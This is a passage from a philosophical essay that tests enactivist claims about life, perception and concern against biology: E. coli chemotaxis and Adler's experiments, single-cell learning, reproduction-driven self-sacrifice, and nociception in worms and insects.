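Other defenders of enactivism try to avoid relying on human experience at all. *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method*, a commentary on Villalobos and Ward, accepts a kind of anthropomorphism and argues that it fits today's life sciences. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, another commentary, holds that enactivists offer a rigorous scientific justification for the purposes they ascribe. If they do, the charge of projection is much weaker, but adaptivity and self-production then have to establish the purposes without Jonas's appeal to lived experience. Hverven and Netland mention a more modest proposal by Kee, another philosopher in this debate, which would reserve sense-making for animals that can feel. That would make the anthropomorphism much more plausible, but enactivists could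 no longer derive sense-making from life itself.

### Does only life have a world?

If the enactivists are right that every living cell, including a bacterium, has a world, then being alive is *sufficient* for having one. But the argument about machines requires life, or at least precarious self-production, to be *necessary* for having a world, and evidence about bacteria alone cannot establish that.

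In *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?* (2011), the philosopher Michael Wheeler questions how closely mind and life are connected. He is sympathetic to functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. A functionalist can accept that this role grew out of metabolism in animals and still expect that states of other kinds of systems could play it.

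Enactivists can reply that some activities depend on the material that performs them. A computer simulation of digestion breaks down no sugar, and a simulated organism runs no risk of dying. Functionalists will point out that a simulated calculator really does add. The disagreement is therefore about whether having a world is more like digesting or adding. Jonas's argument assumes that it is like digesting, because he defines a world by its bearing on the organism's survival. In his review of Jonas's book, Di Paolo leaves open whether a machine would have to metabolise to have purposes of its own or whether values could arise in some other way, and he suggests that robotics might help to answer this.

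It is also doubtful that things can matter only to a being that can die. Homer's gods can't die, but they feel pain when wounded and care deeply about who wins at Troy. If such beings are even coherent, mortality isn't required. Jonas suggests that mortality may be "the narrow door through which value" entered the universe, but even if value began that way, mortality may not be part of what value is. A defender might answer that we can imagine the gods' anger and pain only because we know these feelings from creatures that can be destroyed. This is possible, but it partly concedes the objection, because feeling makes things matter to the gods without any threat to their existence.

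### Perceiving the sugar or caring about it

If a world is by definition an environment as evaluated from the standpoint of a being that has to maintain itself, then a being with nothing to maintain has no world. This follows from the definition alone, so it tells us little about perception. A system with no stake in anything might still represent a table as square from every viewing angle, and might sometimes be wrong about its shape.

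Enactivists would reject this division, because they don't think that an organism first perceives neutral objects and then adds a value to each. Weber and Varela say that the world gains structure only in the light of an organism's "desire". This view is worth taking seriously because there are countless ways to group the light that reaches an eye, and most are useless. A creature's needs could determine which groupings count as things, in which case a creature without needs would have no objects to perceive.

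But the sugar example also suggests a reply. Varela adds that the significance of sucrose depends on regularities in the environment, such as that it forms gradients and can cross a cell membrane. These facts hold whether or not a bacterium is there to use them. Edges and surfaces also exist regardless of what anyone needs. An organism's needs can explain why it responds to some regularities and ignores others, but a designer, or practice at some task, might also direct a system to particular regularities.

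Weber and Varela sometimes make a stronger claim, that only what influences an organism's steady state is real for it. Seeing a distant star is a difficult case for this view. Starlight changes something in the eye, but if that counts as an influence, a camera also meets the condition. If the influence has to affect survival, the star isn't real for most people who look at it.

Jonas's account of sight also weakens the case for the perception premise. He thought that sight, more than touch or hearing, presents an object as a whole, detached from the one who sees it, and that this detachment makes objectivity and eventually science possible. Di Paolo objects that Jonas makes sight too passive, since even a calm look requires the eyes to keep scanning and focusing. But Di Paolo accepts the main point, and moving one's eyes is not the same as needing something. So by Jonas's own account, an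 animal may have acquired sight because it had to eat, but sight lets it see things independently of its appetite.

Jonas has another argument that does concern perception directly. According to Hverven and Netland, he holds that we experience a thing as real only if we feel it affect us and resist our will. For example, someone may try to think a desk away, but it will still be there when they open their eyes. If Jonas is right, a system that never felt affected by anything could register objects without experiencing them as real. This would be an important limit on conscious perception, though not on representation. It also isn't clear why the argument would require mortality, because an immortal being would be just as unable to think the desk away.

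*Life after Kant* also develops its argument more fully for single cells, where it is least clear that there is any perception, than for the animals that plainly perceive. Weber and Varela grant that a many-celled organism doesn't construct itself the way a cell does. They say that the organism inherits autonomy and sense-making through its nervous system, and refer readers to Varela's other work for the details.

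## Does a bacterium perceive, and does its sensing track survival?

The enactivists' standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. This is a case of chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals, which is one of the best-understood behaviours in biology. Biologists have traced it molecule by molecule in the human gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, so we can check whether the bacterium responds to a chemical because of what the chemical does for it.

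### How E. coli finds food

An *E. coli* cell is about one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across and swims by rotating about six thin filaments called flagella. When these turn counterclockwise, they bundle together and push the cell forward in a *run*. When they turn clockwise, they work separately and the cell *tumbles*, then sets off in a roughly random direction. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, gives a swimming speed of about 20 micrometres per second, with runs averaging about a second and tumbles lasting about a tenth of a second.

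The cell moves towards food by comparing the concentration of an attractive chemical now with the concentration a moment ago. If the concentration has risen, the next tumble tends to come later, so runs that happen to lead towards food last longer. The cell can't aim at food directly because it moves too fast for its size to compare the concentrations at its two ends, and collisions with water molecules can turn it by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds.

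Hazelbauer (2012), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, describes the chemistry behind this:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate.
2. The binding inhibits CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors. CheA otherwise passes phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY.
3. CheY with a phosphate group binds to the flagellar motor and makes it turn clockwise. When there is less of it, the cell tumbles less often.
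4. Another enzyme, CheR, gradually attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its usual activity although the attractant is still there. If the concentration falls, the enzyme CheB removes methyl groups.

The first three steps are fast but the fourth takes seconds, so the methyl groups reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, while the binding reflects the concentration now. This lag serves as a short memory. Berg describes an experiment that measured it, in which researchers fixed cells to glass by a single flagellum and gave them a brief pulse of aspartate. The motor turned counterclockwise more than usual for about one second, then less than usual for about three. Mutants without CheR and CheB lacked the second phase. Berg concludes that a normal cell compares the concentration over the last second with the concentration over the three seconds before it.

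A simplified cell that can swim only straight towards food or straight away from it shows how longer runs add up. A run away from the food lasts one second and covers 20 micrometres. If the rising concentration makes runs towards the food a fifth longer, they last 1.2 seconds and cover 24 micrometres. One run each way, with a tumble after each, takes 2.4 seconds and leaves the cell 4 micrometres closer, which is an average drift of about 1.7 micrometres per second, or 6 millimetres in an hour. The extra fifth is only an illustration, but Berg reports the same average drift from a simulation of 100 cells swimming in three dimensions for ten minutes each.

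Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, tracked real cells in gentle chemical gradients. In the steepest of these, cells drifted up the gradient at about 1.7 micrometres per second, although a one-second run straight up it changed the concentration by less than 1 percent. A cell would need about one bit of information per second to know before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling, but in gradients like these its sensors get only about a hundredth of that. They proved that the fastest possible climb grows with the square root of the information, so a cell with a quarter as much information can still climb half as fast. The real cells reached about two thirds of the maximum speed. A cell's response on any single run is little better than a guess in such gradients, but it makes progress because the slight bias adds up over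 many runs.

### Adler's experiments

When the biochemist Julius Adler began studying chemotaxis in the 1960s, many biologists thought that bacteria sensed the energy they got from a chemical rather than the chemical itself. Adler tested this idea in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969). Lecuit reprints the paper's main results for students in *Chemotaxis 1*.

Adler filled a thin glass tube with a solution of one chemical, pushed it into a suspension of *E. coli* and waited an hour. He then rinsed the outside of the tube, spread the contents on a plate and counted the colonies that had grown by the next day. About 3,000 bacteria entered a tube with no attractant, so he subtracted that number from each result.

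Some excellent foods did not attract the bacteria. Adler measured how good a food each chemical was by growing bacteria on it alone. They doubled every 1.2 hours on glucose, and a tube of glucose attracted 187,000 of them. They grew slightly faster on gluconate, a close chemical relative, but gluconate attracted none. Glycerol also fed the bacteria without attracting them. Galactose was a poorer food than any of these, with a doubling time of 2.6 hours, yet it attracted them strongly.

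*E. coli* converts much of its serine, an amino acid, into pyruvate, so a cell that sensed the energy from serine should respond to pyruvate too. The bacteria swam towards serine but ignored pyruvate, even though they used it readily. Adler also checked whether the unattractive foods were disabling the response, and found that bacteria still swam towards an attractant when one of these foods was present.

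In the opposite test, Adler checked whether bacteria would swim towards something they couldn't use. He took one mutant strain with defects in three enzymes that *E. coli* needs to metabolise galactose, and another that lacked the genes for those enzymes altogether. Both swam strongly towards galactose, which he had purified in case traces of glucose were attracting them.

*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) lists three further findings from Adler's paper. Bacteria still responded to an attractant when they had another food available. Chemicals with similar structures competed as attractants, which suggests that they share a receptor, while those with unrelated structures did not. Some mutants could metabolise a chemical but no longer swam towards it. *Escherichia coli Mutants Defective in Chemotaxis toward Specific Chemicals* (Hazelbauer,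 Mesibov and Adler, 1969) describes one such mutant, which had largely lost its attraction to serine but took it up and used it normally.

Adler concluded that extensive metabolism of a chemical is neither required nor sufficient for attraction. A later experiment by Mattingly and colleagues illustrates that it isn't required. *E. coli* cells moved up a gradient of methylaspartate, a relative of aspartate that they can hardly use as food, at close to the best speed possible with the information they had.

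### Present benefit and past benefit

The mutant *E. coli* were attracted to galactose even though they got no benefit from it, and the normal bacteria did not gather in gluconate, which would have benefited them. This is strong evidence that the receptors respond to particular molecules, whether or not those molecules are helping the cell at the time.

Bacterial sensing may still be related to survival. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, a review, cites several studies in which the strongest attractants were also the nutrients that bacteria consumed first. Some bacteria that became able to live on industrial pollutants apparently also evolved an attraction to them. *Metabolic Value Chemoattractants Are Preferentially Recognized at Broad Ligand Range Chemoreceptor* reports that one receptor in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* binds more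 tightly to chemicals the cell can eat than to those it can't, though both attract the cell.

Natural selection probably favoured receptors for chemicals that were usually worth finding. An individual cell responds to these chemicals whether or not they benefit it, much as people find saccharin sweet although it gives them no energy. Its sensing therefore tracks what helped its ancestors survive, which may not be what helps the cell now.

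The galactose mutants were alive and, in Adler's experiments, had grown on another sugar, mannose. They had whatever stake in staying alive a bacterium has, so they don't show that something can sense without a drive. This limits how far they count against the perception premise. An enactivist can say that galactose still matters to them, as an apparent food that turns out to be useless.

But that reply faces a problem, because the receptors, CheA, CheY and the methyl groups explain why the mutant swims towards galactose, and the explanation would be the same if galactose didn't matter to the cell. The results also make sugar-seeking a poor example of adaptivity, because these receptors detect galactose rather than the cell's own condition.

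A bacterium can evidently also survive without sensing its food, at least in a well-stocked laboratory dish. In 1967 Armstrong, Adler and Dahl reported 40 mutants that swam vigorously but didn't respond to the chemicals in their food. The one they studied most closely grew at the normal rate and ate the serine around it, but didn't swim toward it.

### Bacteria that respond to their own energy

Some bacteria do behave as Adler's opponents expected. A respiring cell gets energy by passing electrons along a chain of molecules in its membrane. This drives protons out of the cell, and the resulting proton gradient stores energy, much as water pumped uphill does. In *energy taxis*, receptors respond to the state of this system and steer the cell. According to *Characterization of CetA and CetB, a bipartite energy taxis system*, *E. coli* itself has two such receptors. Aer responds to changes in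 the electron chain, while Tsr, which is also the serine receptor, responds to changes in the proton gradient.

Gladys Alexandre and Igor Zhulin made the most systematic case for energy taxis, in the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*. As Egbert and colleagues summarise their results, they are close to the reverse of Adler's:

| Test | *E. coli* in Adler's experiments | *Azospirillum* |
| --- | --- | --- |
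| A chemical that the cell can't metabolise but that resembles a food | Can attract | Doesn't attract |
| Blocking the metabolism of one attractant | Attraction remains | Attraction to that chemical ends |
| Another food already present | Attraction remains | Attraction to all the chemicals studied ends |

The better a chemical supports the growth of *Azospirillum*, the more strongly it attracts the bacterium. Similarly, Poole, Smith and Armitage found in *Chemotactic signalling in Rhodobacter sphaeroides requires metabolism of attractants* that *Rhodobacter* swam towards the amino acid alanine but not towards aminoisobutyrate, which enters the cell by the same route but can't be metabolised there. *E. coli*, however, swims towards aminoisobutyrate even though it can hardly use it.

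Even Adler's results for *E. coli* may be incomplete. In 1997 Zhulin and colleagues observed it swimming towards glycerol at concentrations similar to those Adler had used. If they are right, at least one of the foods on Adler's list does attract *E. coli*, presumably through its energy receptors, which weakens his claim that being a good food isn't enough to attract it. This doesn't affect the galactose experiment, because the mutants swam towards galactose even though they got no energy from it. *E. coli* most likely uses both kinds of sensing.

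Energy taxis can also affect how well bacteria do. *Salmonella Uses Energy Taxis to Benefit from Intestinal Inflammation* reports that in mice with inflamed guts, researchers recovered fewer *Salmonella* from the colon four days after infection if the strain lacked Aer or Tsr. The Aer result is clearer evidence because Tsr is also the serine receptor.

This is much closer to what Di Paolo means by adaptivity, because the cell's movements now depend on a condition it needs to stay alive. Enactivists would do better to cite *Azospirillum* than *E. coli* following aspartate. But the energy receptors still work by detection. Aer responds to the state of one part of the electron transport chain, which usually indicates how the cell is doing, much as a battery gauge indicates how much charge is left.

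### Can metabolism steer a cell by itself?

Egbert and colleagues went further and asked whether a cell could find food without any receptors. They built a computer model in which each cell contains one self-sustaining reaction. A catalyst uses raw material and a source of energy to make more of itself, and it breaks down over time, so it disappears if supplies run out. Its only effect on movement is that the more of it a cell contains, the more likely the cell is to tumble. A cell therefore tumbles on the spot when it is well supplied and keeps wandering when it is not.

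The team spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square and compared their behaviour with what Alexandre and Zhulin had seen in real bacteria. The cells gathered where food was concentrated. When a second food was available everywhere, they no longer needed the first and stopped gathering around it. A chemical that blocked the use of one food ended the cells' attraction only to that food. The cells also moved away from a substance that poisoned their metabolism.

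In a more complicated environment, two necessary resources increased in different directions and there was a patch of poison. The cells collected where the combination best sustained their metabolism, which wasn't where either resource was most plentiful. They did so even though nothing in them measured the two resources or the poison separately.

This suggests that metabolism-driven behavior has an advantage over receptors. A cell with receptors can respond only to chemicals they bind, whereas a cell governed by its metabolism can leave a poison that none of its ancestors ever met. Egbert and colleagues imagine two chemicals that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. A metabolism-driven cell would avoid each one alone and seek out the two together, without needing special receptors.

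The model is only a proof of concept, as they acknowledge. They chose its chemical energies by hand, partly to produce the behaviour they were interested in. Swimming uses none of the simulated cells' resources, so a cell that has almost run out of catalyst still swims at full speed. They also say that the behaviour doesn't strictly require a catalyst that makes more of itself, and that a simpler reaction would reproduce much of it. That is awkward for enactivists, who hold that things matter to a cell because it produces itself.

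Another difficulty for the perception premise is that sensing can carry less information about the world when it depends more on need. An observer could infer from the level of catalyst how well a cell is doing, but hardly anything about its surroundings, since a high level could come from either of two foods and a low level from poison or hunger. The sensing of Adler's *E. coli* depends less on need. The bacterium can be wrong about what is good for it, but its receptors distinguish serine from aspartate.

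### Detection or representation?

A bacterium clearly detects chemicals around it, because CheA's activity varies with their concentration and changes what the cell does. It is harder to say whether the bacterium also represents anything.

*E. coli* can respond in the same way to the same proportional change in concentration against very different backgrounds. This is one possible reason to think it perceives, because a response that stays the same while the number of bound receptors varies looks a little like perceptual constancy, Burge's mark of representation. But the cell does this by adjusting its receptors to whatever concentration has lasted for a few seconds. Eyes adjust to a dim room in a comparable way, and this alone doesn't amount to colour constancy. Nothing in the pathway separates a property of an object from the stimulation at the cell's surface.

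In 1974, Brown and Berg used an enzyme to produce an attractant throughout a solution of bacteria, so that the concentration rose everywhere at once. The cells made longer runs in every direction, as if each were swimming towards food. They had correctly detected that the concentration was rising with time. As with the lamp beside the thermostat, this was not a mistake about where the food was, because it is the biologist describing the cells who takes a rise to mean food ahead.

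A defender of bacterial representation could reply that the signal's biological job is to lead cells to food, so the signal is wrong when there is no food ahead. On that view, the galactose mutant's signal is wrong too. Chemotaxis can't settle whether having a biological job is enough to make a state accurate or inaccurate, because that is a general question about representation. Binding, phosphate groups and methyl groups fully explain the mechanism, without any mention of accuracy. Berg's simulation uses the name "happiness" for the number that sets the chance of a tumble, but the calculation would be the same under any other name.

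### Stentor and learning in single cells

Some single cells do much more than run and tumble. *Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism half a millimetre to a millimetre long. It anchors itself to a surface and feeds by drawing in water with rows of beating hairs called cilia.

In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how the single-celled *Stentor* avoids an irritant. He released a stream of red particles over a feeding *Stentor*. At first it might do nothing. If the particles kept coming, it bent away from them. If that failed, it briefly reversed its cilia and pushed the water back. Next it contracted into its tube, and after several contractions it broke loose and swam off. The stimulus stayed the same, so the change in behaviour must have come from inside the cell.

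*Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* recounts that Jennings's opponent, the physiologist Jacques Loeb, regarded the movements of simple organisms as forced reactions to influences such as light or gravity. *Stentor* counts against the simplest version of Loeb's view. In 2019 Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena repeated the experiment with plastic beads and confirmed that the responses tend to come in order, though individual cells often skip a step. The choice between contracting again and letting go appeared random, with equal odds.

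*Stentor* can also learn to ignore a harmless touch. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports evidence that this happens through distinct changes of state within the cell. The same review describes *Physarum*, a slime mould made of one enormous cell, which can learn to ignore an unpleasant chemical. When a trained *Physarum* fuses with an untrained one, the untrained one acquires the learned response.

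Such learning may require very little machinery. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) describes minimal genetic circuits for three kinds of it: habituation, in which repeating a stimulus weakens the response; sensitization, in which repetition strengthens it; and a third kind that depends on how the repetitions are spaced. If a few interacting genes can do this, learning of this sort is weak evidence for representation. It changes how strongly or how often a cell responds, which is different from giving the cell a state that accurately represents what touched it.

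*Stentor*'s escalating responses are better evidence of flexible self-protection. In Jennings's experiment, it tries responses that take little effort before it leaves a good feeding place. But a count of how often the irritation has returned could produce the whole sequence, without the cell registering what the particles are or where they come from.

### Is a cell cognitive?

A growing number of biologists think this division underrates cells. Pamela Lyon argues in *The cognitive cell* (2015) that bacteria have simple forms of the abilities that lead people to credit animals with minds. They sense many features of their surroundings, retain information, combine conflicting signals, treat some things as good and others as bad, and coordinate with their neighbours through chemical messages. Animals inherited much of the molecular equipment for these abilities from single-celled ancestors.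 Lyon concludes that cognition is a biological function like respiration, so it would be odd for an account of it to begin with brains. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* likewise calls it "not inappropriate" to speak of a minimal cognition of cells.

The continuity is real, and calling all of this cognition may help biologists to study it. But Lyon defines cognition partly by what it does for an organism's survival and reproduction, and that definition alone guarantees that only something with biological needs can be cognitive. The evidence also fits a more cautious description, because an organism can weigh one influence against another without representing either. *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms*, a review from December 2025, uses the term "decision-like behaviours" for what is seen in slime moulds, pea plants and the single-celled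 *Paramecium*, none of which has neurons.

The biologist Michael Levin compares agents by the size of the largest goal they can pursue, measured in space and time. A bacterium's goals concern a few micrometres and the next few seconds or minutes, while a person may care about what happens on another continent in a century. Levin thinks cells also pursue larger goals together. In experiments at his laboratory, researchers briefly disturbed the electrical signals between cells in a piece of flatworm, which made it regrow with two heads. When they cut these worms again in plain water, the worms regrew two heads again, as if the tissue had stored a different body plan.

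Levin puts thermostats, cells, animals and robots on one continuum and holds that experiments should decide where each belongs, whatever it is made of. If he is right, cells have more in common with minds than most people suppose. But someone who relies on Levin to argue that bacteria have minds will find it hard to deny, before any experiment, that an artefact could have one.

### Does a bacterium feel anything?

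The biochemist Nick Lane goes further than either of them, suggesting in *Transformer* (2022) that feeling may have begun with the voltage across a cell's membrane. A bacterium maintains roughly 150 millivolts across a membrane about five millionths of a millimetre thick. This produces an electric field of about 30 million volts per metre, comparable to the field in a bolt of lightning.

Respiration maintains this voltage, and the cell uses it for much of its work, including turning the flagella. Food, oxygen, poison and damage can all change the voltage, so it reflects how well the cell is doing in its current surroundings. Lane suggests that the simplest feeling could be what these changing fields are like for the cell. The idea is attractive because it would give the cell a unified state closely tied to staying alive, and conscious feeling also seems to be unified and tied to bodily condition.

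Tsr's response to the proton gradient, which includes the voltage, fits the claim that this state guides behaviour, but it doesn't show that the state is a feeling. The charge of a phone's battery also affects everything the phone does, and software can adjust the phone's behaviour as the charge falls. Lane could answer that a phone doesn't use its charge to rebuild itself, but that explanation would rely on Jonas's claim about concern instead of the membrane voltage.

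A further problem is that the mitochondria in a person's liver cells also maintain a large voltage across their membranes, even during dreamless sleep. Perhaps each feels something that the person never notices, but it is hard to see what could count for or against this.

Not everyone who traces consciousness to bodily need would include bacteria. Solms and colleagues connect feeling with needs that routine behavior no longer meets. A bacterium low on energy can do little except keep running and tumbling. *Stentor* would be a slightly better candidate on their proposal because it has several responses to try, though it tends to try them in the same order.

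## Do all living things have a drive to preserve themselves?

Jonas and the enactivists treat staying alive as the basic concern of every organism, and a bacterium that steers by its own energy supply seems to fit their view. But organisms also do things that shorten their lives, and some carry mechanisms that kill them. If organisms aren't built for survival, it is less obvious that a drive to survive could make them perceivers.

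### Survival as a means to reproduction

Natural selection favours heritable traits that leave more copies of themselves in later generations. Staying alive helps with this only because a dead animal can't reproduce or look after its relatives. Biologists make the point exact by calculating how many offspring a newborn can expect to have in its life:

R = l₁m₁ + l₂m₂ + l₃m₃ + …

Here l is the chance of still being alive at a given age, and m is the average number of offspring at that age. Survival appears in every term, but only as a multiplier of reproduction, so a longer life adds nothing to the sum if m is zero in all the extra years (setting aside any help the animal gives its kin).

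In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2025) illustrates this with the male funnel-web spider. The male lives in a den and ambushes passing prey. He could stay there, but no female will come to him, so he has to leave and face the dangers outside to mate. A male who never left would have a high chance of survival (a high l) but no offspring (an m of zero).

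Godfrey-Smith is arguing against the theory that animals act to make their sensory input predictable, but his spider example also bears on homeostasis. The neuroscientist Anil Seth had answered a similar objection by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. That would explain why a starving spider leaves its den, but not why a well-fed one leaves to reproduce, since reproducing doesn't keep anything the same. Godfrey-Smith accepts biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems, but doubts that keeping things steady is the property that matters.

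His other example is corals that release their eggs and sperm into the sea. These are wasted unless a coral releases them at the same time as its neighbours. The coral never finds out whether its timing was right, and good timing doesn't improve its own condition. Di Paolo's adaptivity doesn't cover this case, because it concerns how a system registers its closeness to the limits of its own viability. Natural selection could be said to register the result, since genes for good timing become more common, but that happens to a population over generations and doesn't give any individual coral a stake in the outcome.

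### Dying to breed, and dying for relatives

Pacific salmon stop feeding when they enter fresh water, swim upstream, spawn and die. In 1973 the biologists Charnov and Schaffer worked out when breeding once and dying is the better strategy, for animals that mature in a year. Suppose a fraction j of the young survive their first year, and a fraction a of adults survive from one year to the next. Counting only females, a type that has B daughters and dies multiplies by jB each year. A type that has b daughters and may live to breed again multiplies by jb + a. So dying wins if

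B > b + a/j

If 1 percent of the young and half of the adults survive, a/j is 50. Selection then favours a mother that breeds once and dies if this lets her lay more than 50 extra eggs that would hatch as daughters. Salmon take several years to mature, which complicates the calculation, but they lay thousands of eggs.

A female octopus typically guards her eggs, stops eating and dies at about the time they hatch. Glands that are a normal part of her body shorten her life, so exhaustion alone doesn't explain her death. In 1977 the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky reported that when he removed these glands, a small pair near the eyes, from brooding females, they abandoned their eggs, began to eat again and lived much longer.

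Some bacteria kill themselves as well. A virus that infects a bacterium typically uses the cell's machinery to copy itself and then bursts the cell, which releases the copies. Many bacteria have systems that detect the infection and destroy something the cell can't live without, such as its membrane or its DNA, before the new viruses are ready. The cell dies, but its neighbours escape infection. The biologist William Hamilton's rule says when selection favours a sacrifice of this kind:

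rb > c

Here c is what the organism making the sacrifice loses, b is what the one it helps gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Neighbouring bacteria are often clones, so r is close to 1, and c is small because the infected cell would probably have died anyway. In 2012 Fukuyo, Sasaki and Kobayashi found that suicidal defence succeeded for *E. coli* living in a structured habitat, where neighbours tend to be kin, but failed without that structure.

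This is a difficulty for the claim that a cell, because it produces itself, has the purpose of keeping itself going. The infected cell has also produced the proteins that destroy it. An enactivist could say that the suicide system serves the cell's genes and not the cell. But the receptors that lead *E. coli* to serine are there for the same reason, because cells with them left more descendants. If selection for the good of the genes rules out the suicide system as evidence of the cell's purpose, it seems to rule out the receptors too.

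All of these organisms still preserve themselves to some degree. The spider eats, and a salmon on its way to spawn will dart away from a bear. A drive can exist even when another drive overrides it, as hunger does in someone who is fasting. So the examples show that survival isn't the purpose of organisms, but they don't rule out that every organism has some tendency to preserve itself.

Animals that put their offspring before their own survival are a problem for Jonas's argument that an organism has a world because it can die. A brooding octopus fends off crabs and fish that threaten her eggs while she herself is starving. If those crabs matter to her, they matter because of the eggs. A defender could restate the perception premise to say that a perceiver needs *some* aim of its own, such as survival or protecting offspring. That seems more defensible, but it gives up the special role of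 the perceiver's own possible death, which most of Jonas's argument depends on.

### A worm at a barrier

In animals, the drive to avoid harm works mostly through nerves. The simplest well-studied case is *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Two of them, called the ASH neurons, sit one on each side of the head and respond to several harmful stimuli, including copper and solutions concentrated enough to dry the worm out. Their signals make the worm back up and turn. Detecting actual or threatened tissue damage in this way is called *nociception*, and it can occur without pain.

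The worm's avoidance varies with what else it senses, so it isn't a fixed reflex. *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans*, a review, describes a test in which a strip of copper down the middle of a plate separates worms from diacetyl, a food-like odour. Whether a worm crosses the strip depends on the relative concentrations of copper and diacetyl.

Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016), in *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, used a ring of concentrated fructose instead. They put ten worms in the middle and counted how many had left after 15 minutes. About 30 percent crossed a ring of moderate strength with no odour outside it, and 80 percent crossed when the odour diacetyl was outside. Diacetyl did not increase crossing in mutants without its receptor. A stronger ring kept well-fed worms inside even with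 the odour. Fifteen minutes without food did not change this, but more worms crossed after an hour without food, and more still after five hours.

The team also traced part of the mechanism:

1. The barrier activates ASH, which excites another pair of neurons called RIM.
2. RIM releases a chemical, tyramine, that travels back to ASH and makes it more sensitive to the barrier.
3. Hunger suppresses this feedback, so ASH responds less and the worm is more likely to keep going.

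Well-fed mutants that couldn't make tyramine crossed the strong ring towards the odour, much as hungry worms do. When there was no odour, they avoided the ring normally.

In the copper version, only about 20 percent of well-fed worms crossed, as Matty, Lau and colleagues (2022) found in *Intestine-to-neuronal signaling alters risk-taking behaviors in food-deprived Caenorhabditis elegans*. More crossed after two hours without food, and the effect was largest at three hours. Three hours back on food reversed it. The worms' fat stores hadn't measurably changed by then, so the worms were responding to the absence of food before their reserves ran down. (Hunger mostly didn't get worms past fructose in this set-up, which had a different layout, so the size of the effect clearly depends on the details.)

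A gut infection can cancel the effect of hunger. In *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) fasted worms for six hours, which made them readier to cross a barrier of glycerol and weakened ASH's response to it. Fasting also caused a different pair of neurons to start making a receptor for the odour diacetyl, which those neurons don't detect directly in fed worms. Fasted worms with a gut infection of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* crossed the barrier no more often than well-fed worms. Two other pathogens did not have this effect.

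We can describe the hungry worm as willing to take a risk, but a change in the sensitivity of a few neurons explains much of its behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues could fit the crossing rates with a simulated worm that had a drastically simplified nervous system. The experiments are also some of the clearest evidence that need *influences* sensing, including which cells detect which odour. Hunger reduces ASH's response to the barrier, but the experiments don't show that ASH would detect nothing in a worm that needed nothing.

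### What do injured insects feel?

Bees make a similar trade-off, but they use memory to do it. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) gave each bee two feeders with 40 percent sugar solution and two with 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the bee's group. Coloured markers showed which pair was which. Each bee fed first with all the feeders at room temperature, then with the pads under the first pair heated to 55 °C.

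When all four feeders were equally sweet, heating cut the share of visits to the heated pair from 0.5 to 0.3. Bees tolerated the heat more when the alternatives were less sweet. They went to the 40 percent feeders less often as the alternatives got sweeter, and this decline was steeper with the heat on. The steeper decline would be expected if bees were trading off sweetness against avoiding heat, but the statistical support for it is modest (p = 0.039, with 32 bees), and every bee did the heated test second.

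As the bees gained experience, they also made fewer landings without feeding, from 2.45 in the first foraging trip to 1.09 in the last. Gibbons and colleagues infer that the bees were using the markers to choose, which means the trade-off took place in the brain rather than in the heat sensors. They say this is consistent with a capacity for pain but does not prove it.

The team swapped the colours between bees, so pink marked the heated feeders for some and yellow marked them for others. Neither colour was good or bad until the bee learned what went with it, and it had to be able to tell the colours apart to learn that. Bees probably have colour vision because their ancestors needed flowers, but an individual bee can see things that don't yet bear on its survival.

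Insects also tend their injuries. In *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* (2026), researchers touched one antenna with a hot probe, touched it with an unheated probe, or left it alone. The observers who scored the videos didn't know which treatment they were watching. The researchers give the numbers in *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*, their own account in Down To Earth. All 80 crickets went through all three conditions, and the hot probe was at 65 °C, enough to activate damage receptors without lasting injury. After the heat, crickets were more than twice as likely to groom that antenna and spent about four times as long on it. The grooming tapered off over minutes, which a withdrawal reflex wouldn't do.

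The most recent evidence, from November 2026, concerns longer-lasting injuries. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) cut the foot off one leg of 100 black garden ants, burned the same foot in another 100 and only handled it in a third group. They then put the ants on a plate that warmed in steps to 42 °C. Uninjured ants like 32 °C and avoid 38 °C. Four days after the injuries, ants that had lost a foot walked significantly faster from 36 °C upwards, while uninjured ants did so from 38 °C. In people, a painful response to something normally harmless is called allodynia, and it often follows nerve damage.

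The results for the burned ants were inconsistent. They became active at a lower temperature than the controls but sped up only at a higher one, probably because many were too badly hurt to walk normally. By the fourth day, 30 of the 100 had died, compared with 13 of the controls. Nobody has tested whether painkillers remove the effect in the ants that lost a foot, and Vorjans and colleagues think that should come next. They consider their results far from conclusive but say the findings make lasting pain-like states more likely in insects generally.

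They also explain why this is interesting to find in ants. Workers apparently aren't indifferent to injury, although one might expect selection to have made them so, since they often die defending the colony. An injured worker that protects itself can go on working for its relatives. Because its survival is a means of helping them, selection can preserve self-protection even though workers mostly leave the breeding to their queen.

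It is still unknown whether ants or bees feel anything. If insects felt pain, one would expect them to become more sensitive after injury and to trade off harm against reward. But the worm makes such trade-offs too, and most people would be more hesitant to say that it feels pain.

### Defence without fear in mammals

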